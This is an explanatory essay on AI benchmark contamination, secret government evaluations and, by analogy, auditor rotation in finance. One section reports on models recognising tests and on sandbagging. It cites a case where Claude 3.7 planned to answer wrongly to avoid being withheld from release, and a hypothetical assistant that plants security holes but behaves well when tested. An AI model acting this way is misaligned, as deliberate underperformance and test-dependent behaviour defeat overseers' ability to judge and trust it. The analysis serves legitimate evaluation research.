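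The differences between developers are also hard to interpret. If an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model get different results on one task in five, chance in how the tasks were split would typically make their gaps differ by about 2.8 points. OpenAI's average gap is only 3.6 points larger than Anthropic's, and if one company's models tend to fail the same tasks, averaging six of them removes little of that chance variation. The public half may contain more tasks that suit OpenAI's models. Sorting the models by date would help, since a model finished before the public tasks came out can't have trained on them.

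Whatever the cause, the gaps affect the published ranking, because it uses all 1,000 tasks. If two models both solve 70% of the private tasks, but one has OpenAI's average gap and the other has the open-source average, their combined scores are 74.2% and 71.9%. The top three models in the ranking are within four points of each other, so a 2.3-point difference could easily change a model's place.

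### GIM's baseline from before publication

In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) at Meta measured the gap before releasing any of their 820 problems. Experts wrote the problems, which combine several kinds of reasoning but need little specialist knowledge. In one, a historian asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated October 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which didn't exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

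The researchers kept all 820 problems private until they had tested 22 models. They ran many of these at several reasoning settings, for a total of 47 configurations. Of the problems, 615 are now public and 205 remain private.

The researchers scored the models with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each problem's difficulty and each model's ability together. It measures ability in logits, and the leaderboard spans about three. The researchers estimated each configuration's ability once from the public problems and once from the private ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97. The median difference was 0.13 logits, and 95% of the differences were within about 0.45.

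None of these models could have trained on the problems, so their nearly equal public and private scores give a baseline for how much the two can differ without a leak. Later comparisons need that baseline, and MCP-Atlas's split alone can't provide it. These scores can't show whether publication inflates results.

The scoring method also keeps the average gap close to zero. If a leak helped all models equally on the public problems, the method would rate those problems as easier and leave its estimates of the models' abilities unchanged. The researchers can avoid this in future by keeping the difficulty estimates they made before publication instead of recalculating them with contaminated models.

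They plan to review any model whose two ability estimates differ by more than two standard errors. That limit looks too strict. The published 95% intervals for the whole test are about ±0.05 logits, which implies a limit of about 0.12 logits for the difference between the two parts. While all the problems were still secret, the two estimates already differed by more than that for over half of the configurations. The standard errors are probably too small because five AI judges score each answer and the formula counts their scores as separate evidence, even though the judges mostly agree. A limit of 0.45 logits, taken from the baseline, would raise far fewer false alarms.

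Each problem took about 11 hours of work, so replacing the 205 private ones would take about 2,250 hours, or roughly a year of one person's time. Meta also has a model on the leaderboard, and its competitors have to trust it not to train on the private problems.

### When the private questions were already online

Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *GreekMMLU*, with 21,805 multiple-choice questions in Greek that range from primary school to professional exams. They kept about 23% of the questions in each subject private, 4,948 in all, and made the other 16,857 public. With this many questions, a model that answers 80% correctly would typically show a gap of only about 0.6 points between its public and private scores by chance, so even a gap of two points would be worth investigating.

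However, the questions in both halves come mainly from exams that were already public. Zhang and colleagues argue that many of these exams are in PDF and Word files, which usually fall outside the web collections that developers train on, but they accept that some models may have seen the questions anyway. Withholding questions gives little protection if they were already public, since a model that had memorised the exams would do equally well on both halves and show no gap.

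### Why correlation misses inflated scores

Researchers often summarise the comparison with a correlation, which measures how closely public and private scores follow a straight line. Adding the same number to every public score doesn't change the correlation. Suppose five models score 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on the private tasks, and 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on equally hard public ones. The correlation is 1, even though every public score is 10 points too high.

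Uneven inflation is also easy to miss when the models differ widely in ability. If private scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the gaps have one of 5, unrelated to the private scores, the correlation between public and private scores is 20 / √(20² + 5²), or 0.97. That matches GIM's figure, even though some models would have gained 10 points more than others. The correlation between the two halves of MCP-Atlas is probably also above 0.95, because its models' pass rates range from 40.2% to 82.2%, a much wider spread than that of their gaps.

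A high correlation between public and private scores may be enough for a buyer who only wants to know which of several models is best. But a hospital that requires 90% accuracy before using a model needs to know the size of the gap, since a model with a public score of 94% might score 86% on new questions.

A contest in autumn 2025 shows how differently public and private scores can turn out. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams built AI agents to help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. One track tested how well the agents planned a job, and the other how well they carried it out. All teams had to use the same language model. They could see their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's highest-scoring public entry on 11 hidden ones.

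| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with both scores | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, scores fell by an average of 11 points on the hidden scenarios, but teams with high public scores tended to do well on the hidden scenarios too. In execution, the average barely changed, but a team's public rank did not predict its hidden rank. The public leader dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

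Thirteen teams are too few to support the organisers' conclusion that public execution scores carry no information about hidden performance. The observed correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.5. The scores are also very imprecise. Each scenario is worth 9 points, so the leader's fall amounts to three scenarios. For a team that succeeds about half the time, chance typically moves a score on 11 scenarios by 15 points. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation between scores on even two perfectly matched sets of 11 scenarios would be only about 0.3.

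Planning scores may have dropped partly because the hidden scenarios were harder, as they involved kinds of equipment that the public ones didn't. Picking each team's best public entry also favours entries that got lucky on the public scenarios. One entry serves as a control because it was equivalent to the starter code that the organisers gave everyone, and nobody had tuned it during the contest. Its score fell from 72.7% to 54.5%, a larger drop than average, which suggests that harder scenarios or bad luck caused much of the overall drop.

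The official ranking still gave the public score twice the weight of the hidden one, so a team could gain more by improving on the 11 scenarios it could practise on than by building an agent that coped with new equipment.

### Testing whether a model recites the questions

A curator can look for contamination without a private set by checking whether a model reproduces test questions that nobody showed it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies this test to four base models, which are language models that have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It uses 20 public benchmarks and proceeds as follows:

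1. The researchers give the model a few solved examples from a benchmark, followed by one test question.
2. The model answers, and the researchers let it keep writing instead of stopping it there.
3. A base model usually goes on to produce more questions and answers in the same format, as it would with any repetitive text.
4. A program compares these with the rest of the test set, leaving out everything that was in the prompt.
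5. A question counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the whole question, all its options or context, and the reference answer. Differences in capitals and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced from memory 96% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, along with their reference solutions. In one run it output four consecutive problems, including one that misspells "example" as "examble" in the original. It also reproduced 85% of the school science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74% of HumanEval, compared with 9% for DeepSeek's model and 7% for Tencent's.

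If a model writes out a long test question word for word, including a typing mistake, that is much stronger evidence that it trained on the test than a gap between its public and private scores. The gap could simply mean that the private questions are harder. If the model recites the test questions in order, it probably trained on the dataset itself rather than on scattered web pages that mention it.

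WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that has read one sentence can often write the other. All four models matched 13% to 14% of the test, and the researchers say these matches are not evidence of leakage.

To estimate how much the leaks helped, they recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
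|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, and Tencent's model takes the lead. This new order stays the same under two looser definitions of a leak, which don't require the model to reproduce the answer.

Marking leaked questions wrong assumes that the model couldn't have answered any of them without having seen them. ERNIE solved all six of the HumanEval problems that it didn't recite, but its score drops from 100% to 3.7% because the calculation marks all the others wrong. The calculation also deducts the WinoGrande matches, which account for about a third of the small losses of the DeepSeek and Tencent models.

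The published figures allow a different comparison, between ERNIE's results on the questions it recited and those it didn't:

| Benchmark | Score on recited questions | Score on the others | Other three models, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% | 88% to 96% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 86% to 87% | 72% to 85% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 76% | 50% | 48% to 51% |

On GPQA, ERNIE's advantage comes entirely from the questions it recited. On the other two tests it still scores slightly higher than its rivals. If the researchers had dropped the recited questions instead of marking them wrong, ERNIE would have remained first, with an average of roughly 84.

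That figure is probably too high. A model that trained on the whole dataset would have an advantage even on questions it failed to recite, and the researchers warn that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data was clean. ERNIE's true average is likely between 69 and 84, and narrowing that range would require new questions of the same difficulty. The recitation test can therefore establish that a leak happened, but a matched private set is better for measuring how much the leak inflated the score.

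The two methods could also work together. Curators with a downloadable base model can run the recitation test on their own machines, using their private questions. If the model recites them, the private set has leaked, which the gap alone would not reveal. Companies rarely let outsiders run their best commercial models this way.

### Hidden rules that an agent recalled

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examines finished models that work as agents. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent a task on a computer and checks the result with tests that the agent can't open while it works. Outside researchers can obtain these tests, and a developer could too, so they are not private in the stronger sense.

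One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The task doesn't specify how high or low each voice may sing, although the hidden tests check this. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges in the hidden tests. This example alone is not conclusive, because textbooks give fairly standard ranges for the four voices and the model might have guessed them.

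The comparison with an earlier model is more informative. The researchers had an AI judge look for hidden rules that an agent stated but hadn't found in the task or in anything it read while working. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one such rule in 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one. If the two models were equally likely to do this, a difference that large would arise about one time in 60. When the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning and asked it to list its instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

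Each model had only one attempt per task, and the AI judge may have made mistakes. But the study repeated an earlier audit by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it. That result is harder to explain as a guess.

The researchers also repeated a test called MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 coding tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The researchers interpret these drops as a sign of overfitting. That is possible, but the altered tasks may just be harder, which would also lower both models' scores by similar amounts. Running a model that predates the original tasks would help distinguish between the two explanations.

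The title's claim that leakage is accelerating rests on a few releases. Kimi got worse from one version to the next, but testing four base models once can't establish an industry-wide trend.

### What neither half can reveal

All these comparisons set one test against another. To find out whether private scores are a better guide to practical use, researchers need to check whether public or private scores more closely predict a third measurement, such as the share of a company's own support requests that each model resolves. Dave and colleagues' simulation compared test scores with customer satisfaction, but it calculated satisfaction with a formula.

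The private score should more accurately reflect how often a model succeeds on tasks like those in the test. It may also help a buyer choose a better model if some models' public scores are inflated much more than others'. If the public and private halves of the test rank the models almost identically, a buyer will usually choose the same model from either.

A small gap is even weaker evidence about untested hazards, because a random split leaves the same omissions in both halves of a test. In MCP-Atlas, the user makes a single request and the agent can't ask what it means. GIM is entirely in English and has no audio or video. GreekMMLU contains little dialect or informal speech. A model that misunderstood a Cretan farmer's question about pesticide doses could still do very well on both halves of GreekMMLU, with no gap between them. Faulty grading, like that in SWE-bench Pro, can also go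 unnoticed if it affects both halves.

A curator can make the private tasks different from the public ones, as the AssetOpsBench organisers did with new equipment and ARC Prize did with new game mechanics. A low private score may then reveal a weakness that the public tasks did not test. But the curator cannot tell how much of the gap comes from an inflated public score and how much from the unfamiliar tasks. To check for both problems, the curator needs two private sets, one drawn from the same pool as the public tasks and one containing kinds of task that the pool lacks.

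## Secret evaluations held by governments

Epoch AI and ARC Prize can test a company's best models only with the company's permission, and both have accepted money or free credits from companies they test. A government can pay its own testers and does not sell AI models. It can also legally require companies to give access, and its testers can use secret information that private curators are not allowed to hold.

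Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for secret government evaluations. US law classifies the details of bomb design, so a company needs help from people with security clearance to ask its model the most dangerous questions and judge the answers. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads. Officials questioned Anthropic's models, and they and the company then jointly built a filter to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the filter was about 96% accurate in early tests. Outsiders without clearance can't judge whether those tests covered the right dangers.

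### One evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it keeps its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". In a later research agenda, the institute gave another reason, the "sensitivity of our work".

How long the questions must stay secret depends on the reason for secrecy. If the institute is worried that developers will train for the test, it can publish the questions once it has replaced them, as NIST did with its translation test. But a question about making a nerve agent stays dangerous after the test is retired, so outsiders may never be able to check it.

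The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how it tests a model, or in places how it would like to:

1. The institute picks a model that is likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide.
2. Before getting access, staff write the tests, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and have them reviewed. This saves time later and makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results.
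3. The developer provides the model, ideally along with a version that has no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The institute also wants a guarantee that the developer won't log the questions.
4. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
5. If the results are worrying or surprising, testers spend another week or two working by hand, for example looking for new ways around the safeguards. The most serious cases go to outside specialists or to trials that compare people working with and without the model, which can take several weeks.
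6. The institute reports to the developer before release, and the developer decides what to do.
7. The institute publishes some of the results.

Testers try many prompts and tools to find what makes a model perform best. The institute does this on tasks separate from the ones it scores, to avoid overfitting.

It is still working out how much to tell developers. Suppose testers find a wording that makes a model explain how to culture a dangerous microbe. If they report only that the safeguards failed, the developer may not know what to fix, but a developer given the exact wording may block that wording and little else.

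The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The institute is not a regulator and does not certify any model as safe.

### A 32-step attack that outsiders can't repeat

One of the institute's tests, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a practice network where people or models can carry out attacks safely. The model starts with access to an imitation company network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

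The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the task, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

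Much of this test is public. Besides the scores, the AI Security Institute has published the limit on how much text each model could process (100 million tokens per attempt) and a research paper describing the network in more detail. It gives away Inspect, the software that runs its tests, and in June 2026 it announced that it was releasing more of its research software. But its posts don't include a working copy of the network. To repeat the attempts, an outsider would need that copy and the exact version of the model, which the developer may never release.

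Readers can still work out how much luck could have affected the scores. Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference as large as 3 against 6 would arise by chance about one time in four. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

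Readers depend on what the institute chooses to explain about other matters. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview failed it. The institute disclosed that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers. Without that detail, the owner of a power station might have found the failure reassuring. The institute also warned that neither range has active defenders or penalises a model for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

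The institute built the ranges with SpecterOps, a security firm, which it thanks in the firm's *Cyber Ranges for AI* for designing and building them. SpecterOps also sells dozens of ready-made ranges and makes others to order. Nothing suggests that it has reused The Last Ones, but a developer could buy practice networks from the firm that helped build the test.

The institute also has shorter hacking tasks, which are becoming too easy for the best models even though nobody has reported a leak. Only six take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that the institute can no longer estimate how long a task the best models can handle. Secrecy can't keep a test difficult, so the institute is building harder ranges with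 active defenders.

### NIST's withheld photographs

The US government began testing face-recognition software on withheld pictures in the 1990s, and NIST now runs such tests continuously. Developers send NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own computers. They never receive the photographs, which come from sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police bookings. In its main test of whether two pictures show the same person, NIST has generally limited each developer to about one submission every four months. A developer can learn very little about the hidden pictures from about three scores a year.

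In December 2019, NIST reported on its tests of 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers, which used about 18 million pictures of more than 8 million people. Many of the programs wrongly matched pictures of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white. The DARPA speech test of 1987 could not have found a fault like this, because at most one of its speakers wasn't white.

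NIST's finding is better evidence for using a large, varied set of photographs than for keeping the set secret. NIST found the fault because it had photographs of millions of people from many countries and compared the groups, which it could also have done with public photographs. Withholding the photographs stops developers from training on them, but measuring how far this prevented inflated scores would require a matched public set.

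AI companies are unlikely to accept the same procedure for their best language models, which they keep on their own servers and which need far more hardware than a face-recognition program.

### Civilian and classified testing in the United States

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with other companies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

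Four weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order that gave security agencies a larger role. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several departments to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

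Developers can ask whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless warns clients in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangement.

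Thirty days may be too short for a thorough test. The UK institute's first two rounds take two to four weeks if done one after the other. That would leave two to 16 days for the third, which can take several weeks.

Officials almost immediately told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while they carried out the order, and to take down the May announcement, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal reporter's account based on unnamed sources. CAISI kept testing models internally. In April, the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting, and some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

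The government has also kept the rules of the new arrangement secret. It finalised them in August but had not released them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a freedom-of-information lawsuit by a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to hand over key documents. Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training models on them, but hiding who must be tested, when and by whom does little for that purpose and keeps outsiders from judging whether the arrangement is fair.

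Other parts of government can still test AI and publish the results. In November, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, writes that the chatbots' safeguards failed to stop investigators from developing detailed attack plans. The four rival companies that make them may share a blind spot, or they may have known about the weakness but not managed to fix it.

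### The European Commission's power to demand access

EU law lets a regulator demand access to AI models for testing, which the UK and US arrangements do not. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) when the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it is following the law, or when the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The access can include source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

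The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

However, this power only covers investigations of particular models, and it doesn't create a secret test that every model must pass before release. The Commission must also state the purpose of and reasons for its request, so a developer will have some idea of what the testers are looking for. The power is also of little use without people who know what to ask the model.

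### Secret questions and models that recognise a test

Even if a developer never learns the questions, its model may be able to tell that it is being tested rather than used, an ability called evaluation awareness. For example, if nobody else logs in to a practice network and no one responds to alarms, a model might reasonably conclude that the company that supposedly runs the network isn't real.

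*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. The argument requires only that an AI model behave differently when something looks like a test. The model doesn't need to have intentions, just as the cars had none.

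In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so these figures show how quickly the ability can grow but shouldn't be applied to current models. They also exclude cases where the model recognised a test without writing that down.

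Evaluation awareness can distort a score in either direction. A model may act more carefully on a test of behaviour than it would in use, and it may do worse than it can on a test of dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example in which Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It planned to give enough wrong answers to stay below 50%, then reasoned that this was probably a test of its honesty and answered correctly. Recognising the test improved its behaviour, so the result doesn't show what it would have done if it had believed the threat.

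Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests before putting it to work. The company starts by assuming a 50% chance that the assistant is inclined to plant security holes. If such an assistant planted them at random in 1% of tasks, it would pass all 1,000 tests only about one time in 23,000, so a clean record would be very reassuring. But if it always recognised tests and behaved well during them, it would pass every time, and a clean record would leave the company's estimate at 50%.

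A model that recognises only some tests falls in between. If the assistant recognised 80% of them, only the other 200 could catch it, and it would pass all of those about 13% of the time. If it passed every test, the chance that it was the bad kind would still be about 12%. Adding more secret questions of the same artificial kind would help much less than making the existing ones look like ordinary work.

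Evaluation awareness therefore weakens evidence of safe behaviour more than evidence of dangerous behaviour. A model that attacks a computer it was instructed to leave alone has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. But perfect behaviour on an obviously artificial network is only weak evidence of how the model would behave on a real one. A score for hacking skill is best read as a minimum, because the model may have held back or the testers may not have found the best way to use it.

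### Public and private testers

Few people can check a classified test, and the Epoch AI case shows how many errors can go unnoticed when few people see a test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the US order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision.

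These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But the Department of Defense would choose them, and they already work for the agencies whose tests they would check. They would probably be good at finding errors in an answer key, but they might be slower to tell an important client that its whole approach was mistaken.

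Governments also have their own interests. CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, and its announcement lists understanding international AI competition among the aims of its agreements. Officials who want their country's companies to stay ahead may hesitate to publish a damaging result.

Politicians can also change which hazards a government looks for. In an experiment reported in February 2024, the UK institute told a language model about a teenager who liked French and history, and asked for career advice. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% when they were less affluent. When ministers renamed the institute a year later, they said it would not focus on bias. If government testers stop looking for a fault like this, keeping their other questions secret won't help find it.

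Governments that share one test can also create the common target they were supposed to avoid. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement to develop tests jointly with CAISI's predecessor. A developer could run them once and share the results with safety institutes in several countries. This would save developers a lot of repeated work, but if the tests missed a hazard, every institute that relied on the results would miss it too.

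The classified US threshold creates a different incentive. Developers can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, and a yes or no reveals very little about the test questions. But a company that wants to avoid the extra scrutiny could keep adjusting its model and asking again until the answer is no. It has little reason to do this while the arrangement is voluntary. It would have more reason if customers and officials began to treat the arrangement as compulsory, which Ropes & Gray expect might happen.

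Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared who does the auditing in nine other settings, including aircraft safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They found that public bodies tend to do more of it when the risks are severe and uncertain, the checks are costly and the information is sensitive. They describe four kinds of tester in simplified form:

| Tester | Likely influence on its judgement | Staff and money | Access |
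|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Public scrutiny | Hard to adjust quickly | Security clearances and legal powers |
| Private firm chosen by the state | Wants the state to hire it again, which rewards good work | Tied to slow public contracts | Depends on clearance |
| Private firm chosen by the developer | Wants the developer to hire it again, which rewards leniency | Flexible | Depends on clearance |
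| The developer's own staff | The company's interests | Available at once | Full |

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could handle tests that only need a model's answers, as well as reviews of a company's management and security. Their study shows how other industries divide the work but doesn't measure which arrangement catches more faults.

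The case for private testers is mostly practical. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to test advanced AI. The UK institute had about two dozen researchers in early 2024 and couldn't test every model. Private firms can hire faster, and several firms are more likely than one public body to try different methods. They can also publish results that a government would rather withhold.

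The case for government testers over private ones is stronger when a good test needs classified knowledge, as with nuclear weapons, or when a developer might refuse access. For ordinary coding or medical advice, spy-agency secrecy would add little and would exclude the engineers and doctors best able to spot a bad question. A private firm that the state chooses and pays avoids some of the weaknesses of both kinds of tester, as long as it doesn't also depend on the developers for other work.

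## Rules and results of auditor rotation in financial audit

Companies choose and pay their auditors, the outside accounting firms that check their accounts, and financial regulators have spent decades on the problem this creates. A company prepares its own accounts, and the auditor examines them before investors rely on them. The auditor's staff look at samples of invoices and contracts, ask banks to confirm balances and count some of the inventory. The auditor then signs an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances. A senior accountant called the lead partner runs the work, and a second partner reviews it.

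Auditor rotation is meant to address two problems, one of which is loyalty to a paying client. If a company's managers want to count a $5 million sale in December, although the goods won't leave the warehouse until January, an auditor who refuses could lose a client worth $1 million a year. The auditor may also disappoint people who have become friends.

The other harm is habit, which can affect even an honest auditor. A team that counts stock in the same three warehouses every year may never learn that a fourth is full of goods nobody will buy. A new team might check that warehouse first.

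Partner rotation replaces the person who leads the audit but keeps the audit firm. Firm rotation replaces the whole firm after a set number of years. A new partner has no old friendships with the client's managers, but usually takes over the same staff and files and works for the same firm, which could still lose the client's fees.

### Five years for partners, ten for firms

The American accountants' professional body first required partner rotation in the 1970s, after Congress investigated the industry. Lead partners could serve for up to seven years and return after two years away, according to *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017). Congress tightened the rule after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed.

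Section 203 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* bars a firm from auditing a listed company if the lead or reviewing partner has done audit work for that company in each of the previous five fiscal years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires these two partners to then stay off the company's audit for five years. It lets some less central partners serve for seven years. The firm itself can stay as long as the client wants.

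The European Union limits the tenure of audit firms as well as that of partners. *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* covers "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Under Article 17, an audit firm can serve the same client for at most ten years and must then stay away for four. The leading partners can serve for at most seven years and must then stay away for three. The regulation's preamble, quoted in guidelines from CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, describes the limit on firms as a response to the "familiarity threat".

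Member states can shorten or extend the ten-year limit. A company can keep its auditor for up to 20 years if it puts the work out to public tender after the first ten, or for up to 24 if it appoints two firms to audit it jointly. Accountancy Europe (2022), which represents the profession, counted 18 European countries that allowed an extension by tender, most often by the full ten years. The existing auditor can win the tender, so the rule in those countries may require only that a company invite competing bids once in 20 years.

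### The American argument over firm rotation

In 2002, Congress considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms, but it left the requirement out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study the idea instead. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) reports that the accounting industry lobbied heavily before the requirement was left out.

GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) surveyed the 97 accounting firms with ten or more listed clients, and 74 replied. It also surveyed finance chiefs and audit committee chairs (the board members who oversee the audit) at a sample of the 1,000 largest US companies, and about 60% replied. These companies had kept the same auditor for about 22 years on average.

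About 79% of the audit firms and companies believed that changing auditors raised the risk of missing a serious error in the early years, while the new auditor was still learning the business. 59% of the audit firms said they would probably move their most experienced staff to other clients as a compulsory term neared its end, and admitted that this would make a failed audit more likely.

Nearly all the audit firms expected the first year of an audit to cost over 20% more than later years. Most of the companies expected to spend at least another 17% of the first-year fee on choosing the new auditor and helping it get started. From such estimates, GAO calculated that changing firms might add 43% to 128% of a normal year's fee, though it offered this range only as an illustration.

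Even the top of that range is small compared with a large company's other costs. Audit fees averaged 0.04% of operating expenses among the large companies that GAO checked, so a company with expenses of $10 billion would pay about $4 million a year for its audit and an extra $1.7 million to $5.1 million whenever it changed firms. Changing once a decade would raise its average annual bill by 4% to 13%. Lost knowledge is the more serious objection to firm rotation, since an auditor who doesn't understand the business could miss an error that costs investors far more than the fee.

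All these figures are forecasts from people with a stake in the outcome. Audit firms stood to lose clients they had held for decades, and finance chiefs would have had to explain their businesses to a new team. One critic told the head of GAO, in an open letter in Accounting Today, that the agency's procedures could have led only to the conclusions it reached. But GAO also interviewed investors, regulators and consumer advocates, and most of them agreed with the survey respondents. GAO concluded that the costs were fairly certain and the benefits hard to predict, and advised waiting to see how well the new law worked.

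In August 2011, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had created to inspect auditors, reopened the matter by issuing a concept release, a document that asks for comments on an idea before the regulator drafts any rule. Doty (2011), the board's chairman, argued in *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* that firm rotation could counterbalance the "fundamental conflict" of the client paying the auditor. Hanson (2011), another board member, supported asking the question but urged caution in *Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*.

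Opponents repeated the warnings about cost and lost knowledge. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor at the University of Alabama who had studied both kinds of rotation, told Treasury & Risk that there was little to gain by going from partner rotation to firm rotation. Companies also had few firms to choose from. In 2003 the four largest firms audited companies that made 99% of US listed companies' sales. A multinational leaving one of the four would have had three realistic candidates, and fewer if any were barred from the audit by consulting work they were already doing for it.

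A 2012 law exempted many newly listed companies from any future firm-rotation rule, and in July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from introducing one. The Senate never passed that bill, but by early 2014 Doty was saying that the board was not actively working on term limits. Political and industry opposition seems to have ended the effort, since no new study had shown that firm rotation would fail.

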